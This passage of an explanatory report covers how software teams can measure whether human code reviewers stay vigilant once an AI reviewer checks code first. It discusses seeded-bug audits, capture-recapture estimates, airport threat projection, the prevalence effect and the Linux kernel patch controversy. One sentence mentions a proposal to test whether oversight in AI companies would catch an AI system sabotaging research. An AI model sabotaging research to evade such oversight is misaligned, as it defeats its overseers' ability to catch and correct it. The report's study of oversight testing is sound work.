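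*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring experiment on how easily people can work with AI-assisted code. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. They took about as long whether or not the original developer had used AI, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly.

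The study measured code quality with a scoring system from CodeScene, the lead researcher's employer, but the completion times don't depend on that system. A more important limitation is that the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and each solution added only one feature. The result is compatible with the Cursor study because AI-assisted code for one feature can be about as easy to maintain as other code, while a project that adds code much faster still accumulates more problems.

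### Failed deployments and vendor figures

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, studies failures after release, which are closer to escaped defects than static analysis warnings are. Farrag reports that DORA's 2024 study associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. DORA surveyed about 5,000 people for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which expressed the effects of AI in standard deviations, according to TechTarget. The two years are hard to compare because the scale changed.

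DORA's latest report, from May 2026, on the return on investment in AI, again links AI adoption to less stable delivery, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). In DORA's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. If a team also doubled its deployments from 100 to 200, its failures would rise from 5 to 12, and 5 of the 7 extra failures would come from the additional deployments alone.

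The post also gives a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by about half, which is implausible when AI is speeding up development. The figures probably come from different data or different kinds of average, so the 242% isn't a reliable benchmark for a team.

The timing of a comparison also matters, because failures soon after adoption may reflect the disruption of changing tools. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the DORA report describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months.

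Small teams also have to allow for chance. The *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, describes many organisations whose change failure rates now swing by about 3 percentage points around a benchmark of 4%. A team that deploys 100 times a month with a constant 4% risk of failure would record a failure rate of 1% or less, or 7% or more, in about one month out of five.

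Other vendors publish more alarming figures. Farrag reports that GitClear, which sells code analytics, analysed 153 million changed lines and projected that code churn would double by 2024. Churn is the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks, so it includes ordinary revision as well as bug fixes. Uplevel, another analytics company, found significantly higher bug rates among developers with access to Copilot.

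Such companies and the AI review company CodeRabbit have a commercial interest in the subject. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, places vendor publications in its lowest tier of evidence. The figures give a team reason to check its own records, but they don't show how carefully people review.

### Flat reverts while human review thinned

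The company whose output tripled has records of both review and what happened after changes merged. As AI review spread and people commented on a smaller share of pull requests, reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In a model that compared each developer with their own earlier work, He and colleagues estimated that reverts grew 1.4-fold while pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, the author of an AI-written pull request was 5.3 percentage points more likely than the author of another pull request to open a bug fix in the same repository. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that people who used AI were simply busier. Adjusting for this reduced the difference in bug fixes to 0.3 points, which could easily be due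 to chance. The result was similar after 14 days.

This test is crude because about 45% of pull requests were followed by a fix from the same author in the same repository within a week, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The researchers couldn't see which files each fix touched, so they could have missed a modest rise in fixes that did repair the earlier change.

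Less reassuringly, the company's bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold in the same model, faster than pull requests overall. More new bugs may have been escaping, or developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers didn't have the company's issue tracker, which might have shown which it was. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to identify and could exaggerate the growth.

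He and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The company didn't choose at random which changes to write with AI, and may have used AI for safer ones. A growing number of pull requests can lower the share that are reverts. Counting reverts and quick fixes also misses many defects, production incidents and problems with maintainability. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out some harm.

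The revert rate could also have stayed flat while human reviewers caught far fewer defects. Suppose the AI reviewer finds half of the defects in the changes it reads. As its coverage grew from 19% to 84% of pull requests, the share of all defects it caught would have risen from about 10% to 42%. If the share of the remaining defects that human reviewers caught had fallen from 50% to 22%, the same share of all defects would have escaped.

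Part of that fall would come from changes that skipped human review, and the rest could come from less careful reading. These catch rates are invented, and nobody measured the real ones. The example shows only that a stable revert rate is weak evidence that reviewers stayed vigilant.

### Late discoveries

Escaped defects can take anywhere from hours to months to come to light. Liu and colleagues describe a commit in which Copilot used an undefined constant, causing an error in a test script for Intel's librealsense software. A maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later. A similar mistake in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl lasted 42 days. In another project, an AI agent added a network request with no time limit in December 2024, which could leave the program waiting forever, like the loop in the invoice function. The request was still there when the researchers checked in 2026.

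These delays make recent work look better than it is. Suppose reviewers and tests remove 85 defects and 15 escape, but people find only 5 of the 15 in the first month. Defect removal efficiency is then 85 ÷ 90, or 94%, and falls to 85% once people find the other 10. A team that compares this month's figure with last year's will think review has improved.

The team can avoid this by counting only the defects that people find within a fixed period after each change is merged, such as 90 days. It then has to wait that long for each result, and it will still miss defects that take longer to appear. The share of defects that people find within the period can also change if developers start using the software differently or users report problems faster.

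### Rare failures and missing reports

The most serious failures are usually too rare to reveal a trend. A team that averages two severe outages a quarter will have four or more in about one quarter out of seven by chance alone. A quarter with four outages is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become less careful.

Even a large fall in vigilance may not show up in the total count of escaped defects. In the earlier example, the share of AI-missed defects that a reviewer catches falls from 50% to 13%, and escaped defects rise from 15 to 26. If the underlying rate of escaped defects had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The calculation assumes that people eventually find and report every defect.

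Many escaped defects are never recorded. A developer may notice an old bug while adding a feature and fix it in the same pull request without filing a report. Users may restart the program instead of reporting the problem. If managers judge teams by their escaped defects, people may also label bugs as "improvements", which lowers the count without improving the software.

Changes in reporting can also make quality appear to decline when it hasn't. Suppose 20 defects escape each quarter and people notice half of them. If the team then installs better monitoring and notices 80%, the reported number rises from 10 to 16, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

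### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

To connect an escaped defect with a review, the team has to find the pull request that introduced it. The usual automated method is to look up the lines that the fix changed or removed, then find the earlier change that last touched them.

This method works if a developer fixes the invoice function by correcting the faulty `sleep` line and nobody has edited that line since it merged. If someone reformatted the file in the meantime, the method may trace the bug to the person who reformatted it. If the developer leaves the old lines alone and adds a limit on the number of attempts, there is no changed or removed line to look up. The method is also less reliable when a bug comes from two changes that each work alone but fail together.

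Errors like these tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose 30 escaped defects came from lightly reviewed changes and 10 from an equal number of similar changes that people reviewed closely. If the tracing method assigns one in five defects from each group to the other, the team will count 26 and 14, and a threefold difference will look less than twofold.

A person can correct many of these errors by reading the history of each serious bug. The team also needs to keep a copy of what the reviewer could see at the time, including the AI's comments. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the AI missed the bug or someone dismissed the AI's comment about it.

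### What a defect retrospective adds

In a defect retrospective, a team goes back over defects and records how each one got through. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a version for companies that develop AI. For AI-written work such as pull requests, the company would record:

- whether a person reviewed the work and what kind of review it was
- how much AI helped with the review
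- what each defect was and how severe it was
- whether people found it during review, after review or once the work was in use.

The company would then report the share of work with defects and how long people took to find them, with separate figures for minor and severe defects and for closely and lightly reviewed work. A software team could use almost the same record. The table below sorts 30 hypothetical escaped defects by what happened in review.

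| What happened in review | Escaped defects | Of these, severe | What to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reported the defect and a person dismissed it | 3 | 1 | How people respond to correct comments |
| The AI missed it and a person approved the change | 14 | 2 | Human catch rate on AI misses |
| The AI missed it and no person reviewed the change | 9 | 0 | Which changes skip human review |
| Nobody could have found it by reading the code | 4 | 1 | Testing and monitoring |

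Only the 14 defects in the second row are direct evidence of how well people find what the AI misses. If the total had risen because of the nine changes that skipped human review, telling reviewers to concentrate harder would not help.

Retrospectives can also supply part of the total number of bugs the AI missed, which review logs lack. If human reviewers found 6 of those bugs and 14 are known to have escaped, a first estimate of h is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. This is probably too high, because some bugs that people missed will not have been discovered yet. If another 14 are still hidden, h is actually 6 ÷ 34, or 18%.

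The estimate is most useful for changes of similar risk that have had the same time for bugs to appear. Teams often give their riskiest changes the closest review, so those changes may have more escaped defects even if the review helped. As with any estimate of h, the team also needs to know how hard the missed bugs were to find. Someone who already knows where a bug is may wrongly think the reviewer should have spotted it easily.

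Chan and colleagues point out other problems. People may disagree about what counts as a defect, and "human review" can mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit. Existing checks may also catch mistakes typical of people better than those typical of AI. If so, AI-written changes could appear safer only because more of their defects go undetected.

Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives are lagging indicators and provide no clear threshold for when automation has gone too far. A team can set its own threshold, such as requiring two human reviewers for payment code after both the AI and a person miss a severe defect. But it will still learn about the problem only after the defect has got through.

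Chan and colleagues suggest applying their record to a random sample of work, which could reveal defects that nobody has reported. A software team would do this by reviewing a random sample of merged pull requests again. If only one or two bugs remain in every 100 pull requests, as in the earlier example, a second person would have to read all 100 to find them, and might still miss them.

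## What have software testing and airport screening learned from planting errors?

A team that plants a bug knows the bug exists, so it doesn't have to search 100 pull requests for the one or two bugs that reviewers missed. Software testers call this error seeding, and they call the planted bug a seeded bug. Gerald Weinberg described the practice in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* in 1971 as a way to train, motivate and evaluate programmers. The practice came from SAGE, an American air-defence system that used the same method to keep radar operators alert.

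### Estimating real bugs from planted ones

Harlan Mills of IBM turned seeding into a way to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. *Software Quality*, an article about testing, explains why testers need such an estimate. When they find many bugs early on, many more probably remain, but they might think that few are left.

Suppose a team plants S bugs, and reviewers find s of them along with n real ones. If reviewers find the same share of real bugs as of planted ones, then:

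estimated real bugs = n × S ÷ s

For example, a team plants 20 bugs in code that the AI reviewer has already checked. Its human reviewers find 10 of them, plus 15 real bugs. The estimated total is 15 × 20 ÷ 10, or 30 real bugs, which would leave 15 still in the code. The reviewers' catch rate on AI misses is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, a figure the team can't get from review logs.

This works only if planted and real bugs are equally easy to find. If the planted ones are easier and reviewers find 16 of the 20, the estimate falls to about 19 real bugs. The team would think 4 remained when there were really 15.

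Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. In the example, finding 10 of the 20 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate from 27% to 73%, so the 15 real errors found could imply a total of 21 to 55 real errors.

### Estimating from the overlap between two reviewers

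Capture-recapture gives a similar estimate without planting anything. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries the mark. In code review, the bugs that one reviewer finds serve as the marked fish:

estimated bugs = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose there are 100 bugs. The AI reviewer finds 70 and a person, working independently, finds 50. The person should also find half of the AI's 70, so 35 bugs appear on both lists. The formula gives 70 × 50 ÷ 35, or 100, the correct total.

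It fails if the person starts from the AI's review. In the table, the true number of bugs is always 100.

| How the person reviews | Bugs on the person's list | Also on the AI's list | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50 | 35 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Confirms 60 of the AI's findings and adds 4 | 64 | 60 | 75 | 1 | 26 |
| Confirms all 70 and adds 4 | 74 | 70 | 74 | 0 | 26 |

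When a human reviewer follows the AI, their findings overlap more, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many bugs both missed. If the person confirms every AI finding, that estimate is zero, however many bugs remain. A team could therefore get its most reassuring estimate when its human reviewers add the least to the AI's review.

Working separately doesn't fully solve this, because some bugs are hard for everyone to find. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 bugs, Claude Opus 5 found 719 and the original human reviewers had caught 500, with 398 found by both. The formula gives an estimated total of about 903 bugs. Claude and the human reviewers found 821 different bugs between them, so the estimate implies that 82 were missed, but the actual number was 179. The benchmark's design affects the size of this error, but most of the human reviewers had worked without AI, so the overlap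 can't come mainly from people copying AI reviews.

Researchers met the same problem in software inspections, where they introduced capture-recapture in 1992. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam noted that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed correcting the estimate with a factor drawn from experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that the underestimates were substantial and that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, while a person working with one AI reviewer makes only two.

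*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review of the first decade of this research by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most software studies had evaluated the models, and it called for more experience of applying them. The testing consultancy DevelopSense objects that the method also treats all bugs as equally important. One tester may find a few critical bugs while another finds many trivial ones, and a count of the remaining bugs doesn't show which kind they are.

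### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports have planted errors in live work for years. Threat image projection (TIP), a function of X-ray machines, adds a picture of a fictional weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners see a message when they catch a projected image or fail to report one in time. If they raise the alarm over something else, they see a message that the machine added nothing, so the object could be a real threat.

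Real weapons are so rare that airport screeners would get almost no feedback without threat image projection (TIP), which inserts images of threats into X-ray scans. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require TIP and that operators whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

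Hofer and Schwaninger strongly recommend aggregating the data before judging individuals. A screener who catches 80% of projected weapons in the long run will catch six or fewer in about 12% of samples of ten. Pooled data can also show when attention slips. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, cites a checkpoint study in which detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when workload was high.

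There is less evidence that TIP helps screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that didn't, and screeners said TIP made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ from others in their training or staff. TIP performance data are also classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

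*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases among mammograms did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each one. Double reading is a demanding comparison because the second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses, so planted cases might still help a person who works alone.

### Why people miss rare targets

One reason to plant threats is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

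The rarity of targets could make people worse at telling them from other objects (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a stricter criterion). *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the summary of a later experiment in which Wolfe and Van Wert gradually raised and lowered the share of images with a target over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to decide that an image contained no target followed these changes, but their sensitivity stayed the same. When almost every image contained a target, people raised more false alarms.

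*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers' criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. Professional searchers showed about the same shift as novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some with weaker results went unpublished, but the average shift is so large that an effect would probably remain if they were included.

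Some of the misses in these experiments may just be mistaken key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among other objects and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of images with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
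| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers showed no significant prevalence effect. They had apparently noticed many of the tools but pressed "absent" out of habit before they could stop. In 2009, however, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people still frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their answers.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts drifted during a search, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to this drifting. If they are right, people miss rare targets partly because their vigilance lapses, and not only because of how much evidence they demand before reporting one.

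### Do planted targets help people find real ones?

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

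Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the planted targets through the work, as TIP does, has the same benefit. They asked 102 students to search among Ls for a letter T, which appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms stayed very rare.

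In the next experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at objects that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often, which may explain the result. A software team that plants only missing-header bugs might likewise get reviewers who check every header but are no better at noticing a faulty access rule.

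Planted targets helped even when people got no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues think the benefit comes mainly from making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback so that people learn about the planted targets they missed. Letters are much simpler than weapons or bugs, and the researchers leave open whether planting a variety of weapons would help people find weapons in general.

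### A better AI reviewer leaves rarer bugs

An AI reviewer could produce a prevalence effect just by removing bugs before human review. In the earlier example, it cuts the share of pull requests that contain a bug from 10% to 3%, within the 2% to 5% range that most of the rare-target experiments used. A human reviewer may then demand stronger evidence before objecting, and so miss a larger share of the remaining bugs.

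People can still find them, so this isn't deskilling. It doesn't require misplaced trust either, because the people in Wolfe's original experiment had no automated aid to rely on. The same thing could therefore happen to a reviewer who doesn't know an AI has already checked the code.

The team would usually still be better off with the AI. A colleague who catches half of the bugs lets through 5 bugs per 100 pull requests without the AI and 1.5 with it. If the colleague's catch rate then falls to 40%, that rises only to 1.8. Some of the drop in catch rate is sensible, as the threshold formula showed, but people may not make enough allowance for how serious a bug could be. A 2024 study of drivers by Song and Wolfe found the prevalence effect even for highly dangerous road hazards.

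The effect could be much stronger for particular kinds of bug. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, and found that detection fell steeply for the rarest ones. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

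Suppose one pull request in 200 contains an endless retry loop, and the AI reviewer catches 95% of these. Someone who reviews five pull requests a week would go from seeing such a loop about every nine months to seeing one about every 15 years.

The effect may be weaker in code review than in the laboratory. Reviewers spend minutes on a change instead of seconds, and can usually withdraw an approval before the change merges, so accidental clicks should matter little. They also rarely find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was much larger when people got feedback after every answer, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. In experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, rarity made people significantly more reluctant to report a target only when they had such feedback.

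None of these experiments used code, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown. Planting bugs could also hide the effect. If 3 of every 100 pull requests contain a real bug and a team plants bugs in another 10, then 13 of every 100 will contain a bug, which is more than before reviewers had the AI. Reviewers may then catch a larger share of the planted bugs than they would of real bugs in an ordinary week.

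## How would a team run a seeded-bug audit of its reviewers?

In a seeded-bug audit, a team plants known bugs in pull requests that its reviewers handle during normal work, then counts how many the reviewers find. If the AI reviewer has missed those bugs, the count directly measures how often people catch what the AI misses. No organisation appears to have published results from such an audit of people who review code at work, so a team would have to build its own procedure from experiments, proposals and similar checks in other fields.

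### The closest precedents

*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes a study that added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. On average, reviewers noticed about three of the nine at best. People can evidently miss most planted errors without any AI to rely on, so a low score in a team's first audit wouldn't show that its reviewers had got worse.

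The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange audits volunteers who review other people's posts. According to Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?*, the network mixes posts of known good or bad quality into the volunteers' normal queue and immediately tells the volunteers whether they judged each one correctly. It introduced the audits because some people were approving everything. Judging a post is usually much quicker than reviewing code, but the volunteers are doing real work and don't know which posts are tests.

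Bitcoin developers have debated a closer equivalent. In *Mock introducing vulnerability in important Bitcoin projects*, Prayank (2021) proposed submitting pull requests with hidden security flaws to see whether reviewers would notice them. After weeks of discussion, Prayank committed to trying this on three projects within six months. Nine months later, in the last message of the thread, Towns (2022) wrote that there had been no public report and asked whether this meant a flaw had got in.

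Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal to test whether oversight inside AI companies would notice an AI system trying to sabotage their research.

### Choosing and building the bugs

The best source of seeds is the team's own past failures, especially bugs that both the AI reviewer and a person missed. In their experiment, Tufano and colleagues instead modelled the planted issues on a general classification of what reviewers find, in which 77% of findings concern maintainability. A team worried about outages needs a different mix of issues.

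Yang and colleagues advise teams to apply their benchmark's method to their own repositories. A team would collect review comments that led to a bug fix, and later fixes that it can trace to the change that introduced the bug. Only 865 of the 8,639 review discussions that the researchers sampled yielded a suitable bug. They then checked by hand 40 bugs that the finished process had produced, and judged 37 to be valid.

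Reviewers may remember the original bugs, so the team should plant the same type of fault in new code. For example, to repeat the invoice function's mistake of assuming that a header is present, the team could use a function that downloads a supplier's price list page by page and requests the same page forever if a reply leaves out the next page number.

Each seeded bug should be placed in a change the team wants anyway. The faulty version must pass the automated tests, and a reviewer must be able to find the bug from the code and documents available. Someone who didn't build the seed should confirm both points and write down how to trigger the bug. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert took about five minutes to check each of 12 pairs of short programs, one clean and one with a planted defect. Checking a realistic pull request would take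 longer.

### Running the AI reviewer first

Next, the team runs its AI reviewer on every seed with its normal settings and keeps only the seeds the AI misses. If the AI catches 70% of them, the team needs to build about 67 seeds to have 20 left.

Seeds that the AI catches measure how people respond to correct comments. Suppose a team plants 20 bugs without first removing the ones the AI catches. The AI reviewer points out 14, and a person accepts all 14 comments but finds only one of the other six. The review catches 75% of the seeds, although the person found only 17% of those the AI missed. The team can keep some of the 14 to measure how often people dismiss correct comments, but it should report that result separately.

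AI reviewers don't find the same bugs on every run, so the team should save the AI review of the final pull request and show people that exact review. When the AI reviewer is upgraded, the team should rerun it on all the seeds and compare the periods before and after the upgrade using only the seeds that both versions miss.

The team must also give the same seeded bugs to reviewers who see no AI output. Otherwise, it can't tell whether reviewers missed the bugs because they were hard to find or because the AI's review led them to search less.

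To make this comparison, the team can hide the AI's review on randomly chosen pull requests until the human reviewer has submitted theirs. These should include ordinary pull requests, or a missing AI review will reveal which ones contain seeded bugs. No one should review the same seeded bug twice.

### Placing the seeds among clean changes

A seeded pull request should look like any other, with a typical size and description and an author whose work the reviewer normally sees. In the discussion of Prayank's proposal, one developer pointed out that people may review long-standing contributors less closely, which seeds from new accounts wouldn't test. Another suggested choosing the authors by a secret lottery, so that reviewers would stay alert whoever had written the code. The authors need to agree to take part, since they will be temporarily misleading a colleague.

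The audit also needs clean changes, to measure how often reviewers report bugs that aren't there. The easiest way to get them is to give some reviewers the correct version of a change and others the faulty version. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which tests how AI agents repair code, used 25 pull requests with planted defects and 5 without. Five would be too few here, because even if reviewers raised no false alarms on them, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 43%. With 20 clean changes, that limit falls to 16%.

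Without clean changes in the audit, a team can mistake reviewers who object more often for reviewers who have become better at detecting bugs. Suppose reviewers catch 10 of 20 seeded bugs in the first audit and 12 of 20 in the second, but their false alarms rise from 2 to 6 out of 20 clean changes. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they tell faulty code from sound code, has fallen from 1.28 to 0.78 even though they caught more bugs.

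### Did the reviewer object for the right reason?

A reviewer may object to a seeded pull request without having noticed the bug. The team should therefore write a scoring rule for each seed before anyone reviews it, as the researchers did in *Fixed or Deleted?*. For the price-list function, the rule might look like this:

| Reviewer's comment | Score |
|---|---|
| "What if the next page number is missing?" | Caught |
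| "Stop after a fixed number of requests" | Caught, because this change would end the endless loop |
| "Please add more tests" | Missed |
| "This function should be in another file" | Missed |
| No comment, approved | Missed |

The person who scores the reviews shouldn't know whether the reviewer saw the AI's output. The team should also count a bug as caught if the reviewer mentioned it to the author in chat or in person. On the clean changes, only a claim that the code has a bug counts as a false alarm, so requests for a better name or a simpler design don't count.

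Scoring by hand takes time, but automatic scoring can be badly wrong. In a discussion on Server Fault, a Stack Exchange site for system administrators, one participant said reviewers were failing more than half of one type of audit. When the participant graded the same reviews by hand, over 90% passed.

### Blocking the merge and telling the reviewer

The team must make it impossible to merge a seeded pull request, even if everyone approves it. A required automated check can do this by failing any pull request on a private list of seeded ones. The check should run on all pull requests so that its presence doesn't reveal which ones are seeded. The team should test it on a harmless change before planting the first bug.

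Blocking the merge may not be enough. Prayank noted that some people run code from unmerged pull requests. The team also has to stop its systems from building or deploying the seeded branch, and delete the branch afterwards so that no person or coding agent copies from it.

After the review, the team should tell the reviewer that it was an audit, show them the bug and say whether they caught it. Airport screeners get similar feedback on the fake weapons projected into their X-ray images. If other people still have to review the same seeded bug, the team can wait a week or two to give the details and ask the reviewer not to discuss the audit until then. The author can then merge the correct version, with any useful improvements the reviewer suggested.

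The team should also ask each reviewer whether they suspected an audit and, if so, when. It shouldn't discard the results of everyone who did, because a careful reviewer may have become suspicious after finding the bug.

### How many seeds does an audit need?

A small audit gives only a rough estimate. The table shows 95% intervals for 20 seeded reviews, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples. The earlier range for 10 of 20, 27% to 73%, is slightly wider because it comes from a more cautious method.

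| Seeds caught out of 20 | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% to 30% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 15 | 53% to 89% |

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* has the same problem. The checks it tested caught 10 of 12 planted defects, but the interval for that detection rate runs from 55% to 95%.

Detecting a change takes many more reviews. The next table shows how many a team needs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes the team merges 50 pull requests a week and plants a bug in 5% of them.

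| Catch rate falls from 50% to | Seeded reviews per period | Weeks per period |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 390 | 156 |
| 35% | 170 | 68 |
| 30% | 95 | 38 |
| 13% | 25 | 10 |

The same numbers apply when a team compares two groups in a single audit. The team needs about 170 seeded reviews in each group to detect a difference between a 50% catch rate without AI output and a 35% catch rate with it.

These figures assume that every review is independent, as if 170 different people each reviewed one seed. When the same people review repeatedly, the team needs more, because some people are consistently better at finding bugs. The usual correction multiplies the total by:

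1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of seeds each person reviews, and ρ measures how much more alike one person's results are than results from different people, usually from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.05 and each person reviews 17 seeds, the team needs 1.8 times as many reviews, or 306 from 18 people. A team of only ten would need about 108 reviews from each person, because each extra review by the same person adds less information.

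That correction applies in full when the team compares different people. Comparing each person with their own earlier results removes lasting differences in skill, so it takes fewer reviews. Some people may still change more than others, so the team needs enough reviewers to tell a general decline from a large drop in one or two of them. It also needs varied seeded bugs. Showing the same 20 bugs to more people gives a better estimate for those 20, but those bugs may not represent everything the AI reviewer misses.

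### What a small team can measure

A team of five could have each person review four or five seeded bugs over a few months. That is enough to reveal whether people have almost stopped finding what the AI misses, and it could probably detect the drop from 50% to 13% in the earlier example. It could also find a weak point in the review process, such as a type of change that people approve without opening the relevant file, but the team would need to follow up to measure how often that happens.

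The same team can't reliably detect a fall from 50% to 35%, so a result of "no significant change" wouldn't show that its reviewers were as vigilant as before. It also can't compare types of bug. If 20 seeds cover four types, there are only five of each, and catching three of one type and one of another could easily be chance.

Teams in the same company could pool results if they use the same scoring rules. A small team on its own would do better to plant all its seeded bugs in the code where a missed bug would do the most harm. Test sessions outside normal work can supply more attempts, but they measure what people can find when they know to look for bugs.

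### Consent and the Linux kernel patches

Researchers at the University of Minnesota showed how much harm a secret audit can do. According to a timeline quoted in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021), in August 2020 they used false identities to send patches (proposed code changes, much like pull requests) to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to see whether reviewers would notice deliberate flaws.

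The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that none of the four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, got past review. Even if reviewers had spotted the flaws in the other three, catching three out of three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 44%, so the experiment could reveal very little about how well kernel developers review code.

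It created a great deal of work for those developers. In April 2021, the same research group submitted five poor patches in good faith as part of a later project. A senior maintainer mistook them for another test and announced a ban on contributions from the university, as readers recounted in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Developers then had to re-review 435 earlier contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The researchers apologised for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission", in a letter quoted by Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*.

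The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to get explicit agreement from the individual developers they study. Developers who accept patches have agreed to receive honest contributions, but the guidelines state that intentionally flawed ones are "not consented to".

Some LWN readers compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. One reader replied that a senior person authorises those tests and that employees have usually agreed to terms that allow them. A software company could make the same argument, but employees can't easily refuse their employer's terms. It would be better to ask each reviewer separately and let them decline without their manager finding out.

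Reviewers can agree to the audit without knowing which pull requests are part of it. The team could tell them that a few pull requests over the next six months will contain planted bugs and that none of those pull requests can be merged. It could also tell them who will see the results. Those who agree may be more careful than those who decline, so the team should report how many declined.

One of the Bitcoin developers argued against letting anyone opt out, because nobody can opt out of a real attack. Another, Luke Dashjr, thought every such test was harmful because it wastes contributors' time, and wanted at least a simple way to opt out. The first argument is a reason to want everyone to take part, but a team that forces people to do so may lose the trust that makes them report their own mistakes.

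### Other objections

#### The seeds may be unrealistic

A planted bug may be easier to spot than a real one because its author added it to finished code. It helps to base the seeds on past failures and to have a colleague try to pick them out from a set of real past bugs. If the colleague can do so reliably, the team should rebuild the seeds. Realism matters less when comparing reviewers with and without AI output, since both groups get the same seeds. But seeds so obvious that everyone finds them could still hide a difference between the groups.

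#### People will talk

Reviewers who have seen a seed may tell others about it. A team can limit this by using each seed only a few times within a short period. Reviewers may also recognise a seed on their own, but that isn't always a problem. Stack Exchange points out that reviewers usually have to look closely at a post to discover that it is an audit, and the audit is meant to encourage close attention.

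#### The audit may make people more vigilant

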